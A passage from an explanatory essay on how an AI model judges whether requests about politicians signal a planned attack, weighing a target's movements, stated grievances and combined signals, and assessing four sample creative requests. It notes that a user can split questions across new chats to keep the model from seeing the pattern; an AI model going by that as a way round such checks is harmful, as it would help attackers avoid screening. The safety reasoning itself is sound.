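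A request for a real person's current movements is also strong evidence that a user is planning an attack. A fiction writer may want to know what a minister's office looks like, but she doesn't need to know which door the minister will use on Thursday. A stated grievance is weaker evidence on its own, since many people who hate a politician want only to mock him.

The signals mean much more in combination. Claude caught the user in Dublin by considering his questions together, since none was damning by itself. An assistant is less able to do this than the company that runs it. A user can start a new chat for every question, as the author of a long book might do innocently, and the model may then see only the question about the knife shop. The company's reviewers can look across the whole account, although Van Rootselaar's second account shows that this has limits too.

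The four sample requests contain few of these signals. The historical scene has none. The monologue expresses a grievance, but it is the gunman's rather than the user's, and the attack is over. The invented plot names a living minister, but as the culprit rather than the target. Only the version of the satirical poem with the hotel and the date combines a real person with a place and a time, and even then the user has asked only for verse. An assistant could reasonably write the poem without those details, and could reasonably stop if the comedian replied that the leader's actual arrival time was essential to the joke.
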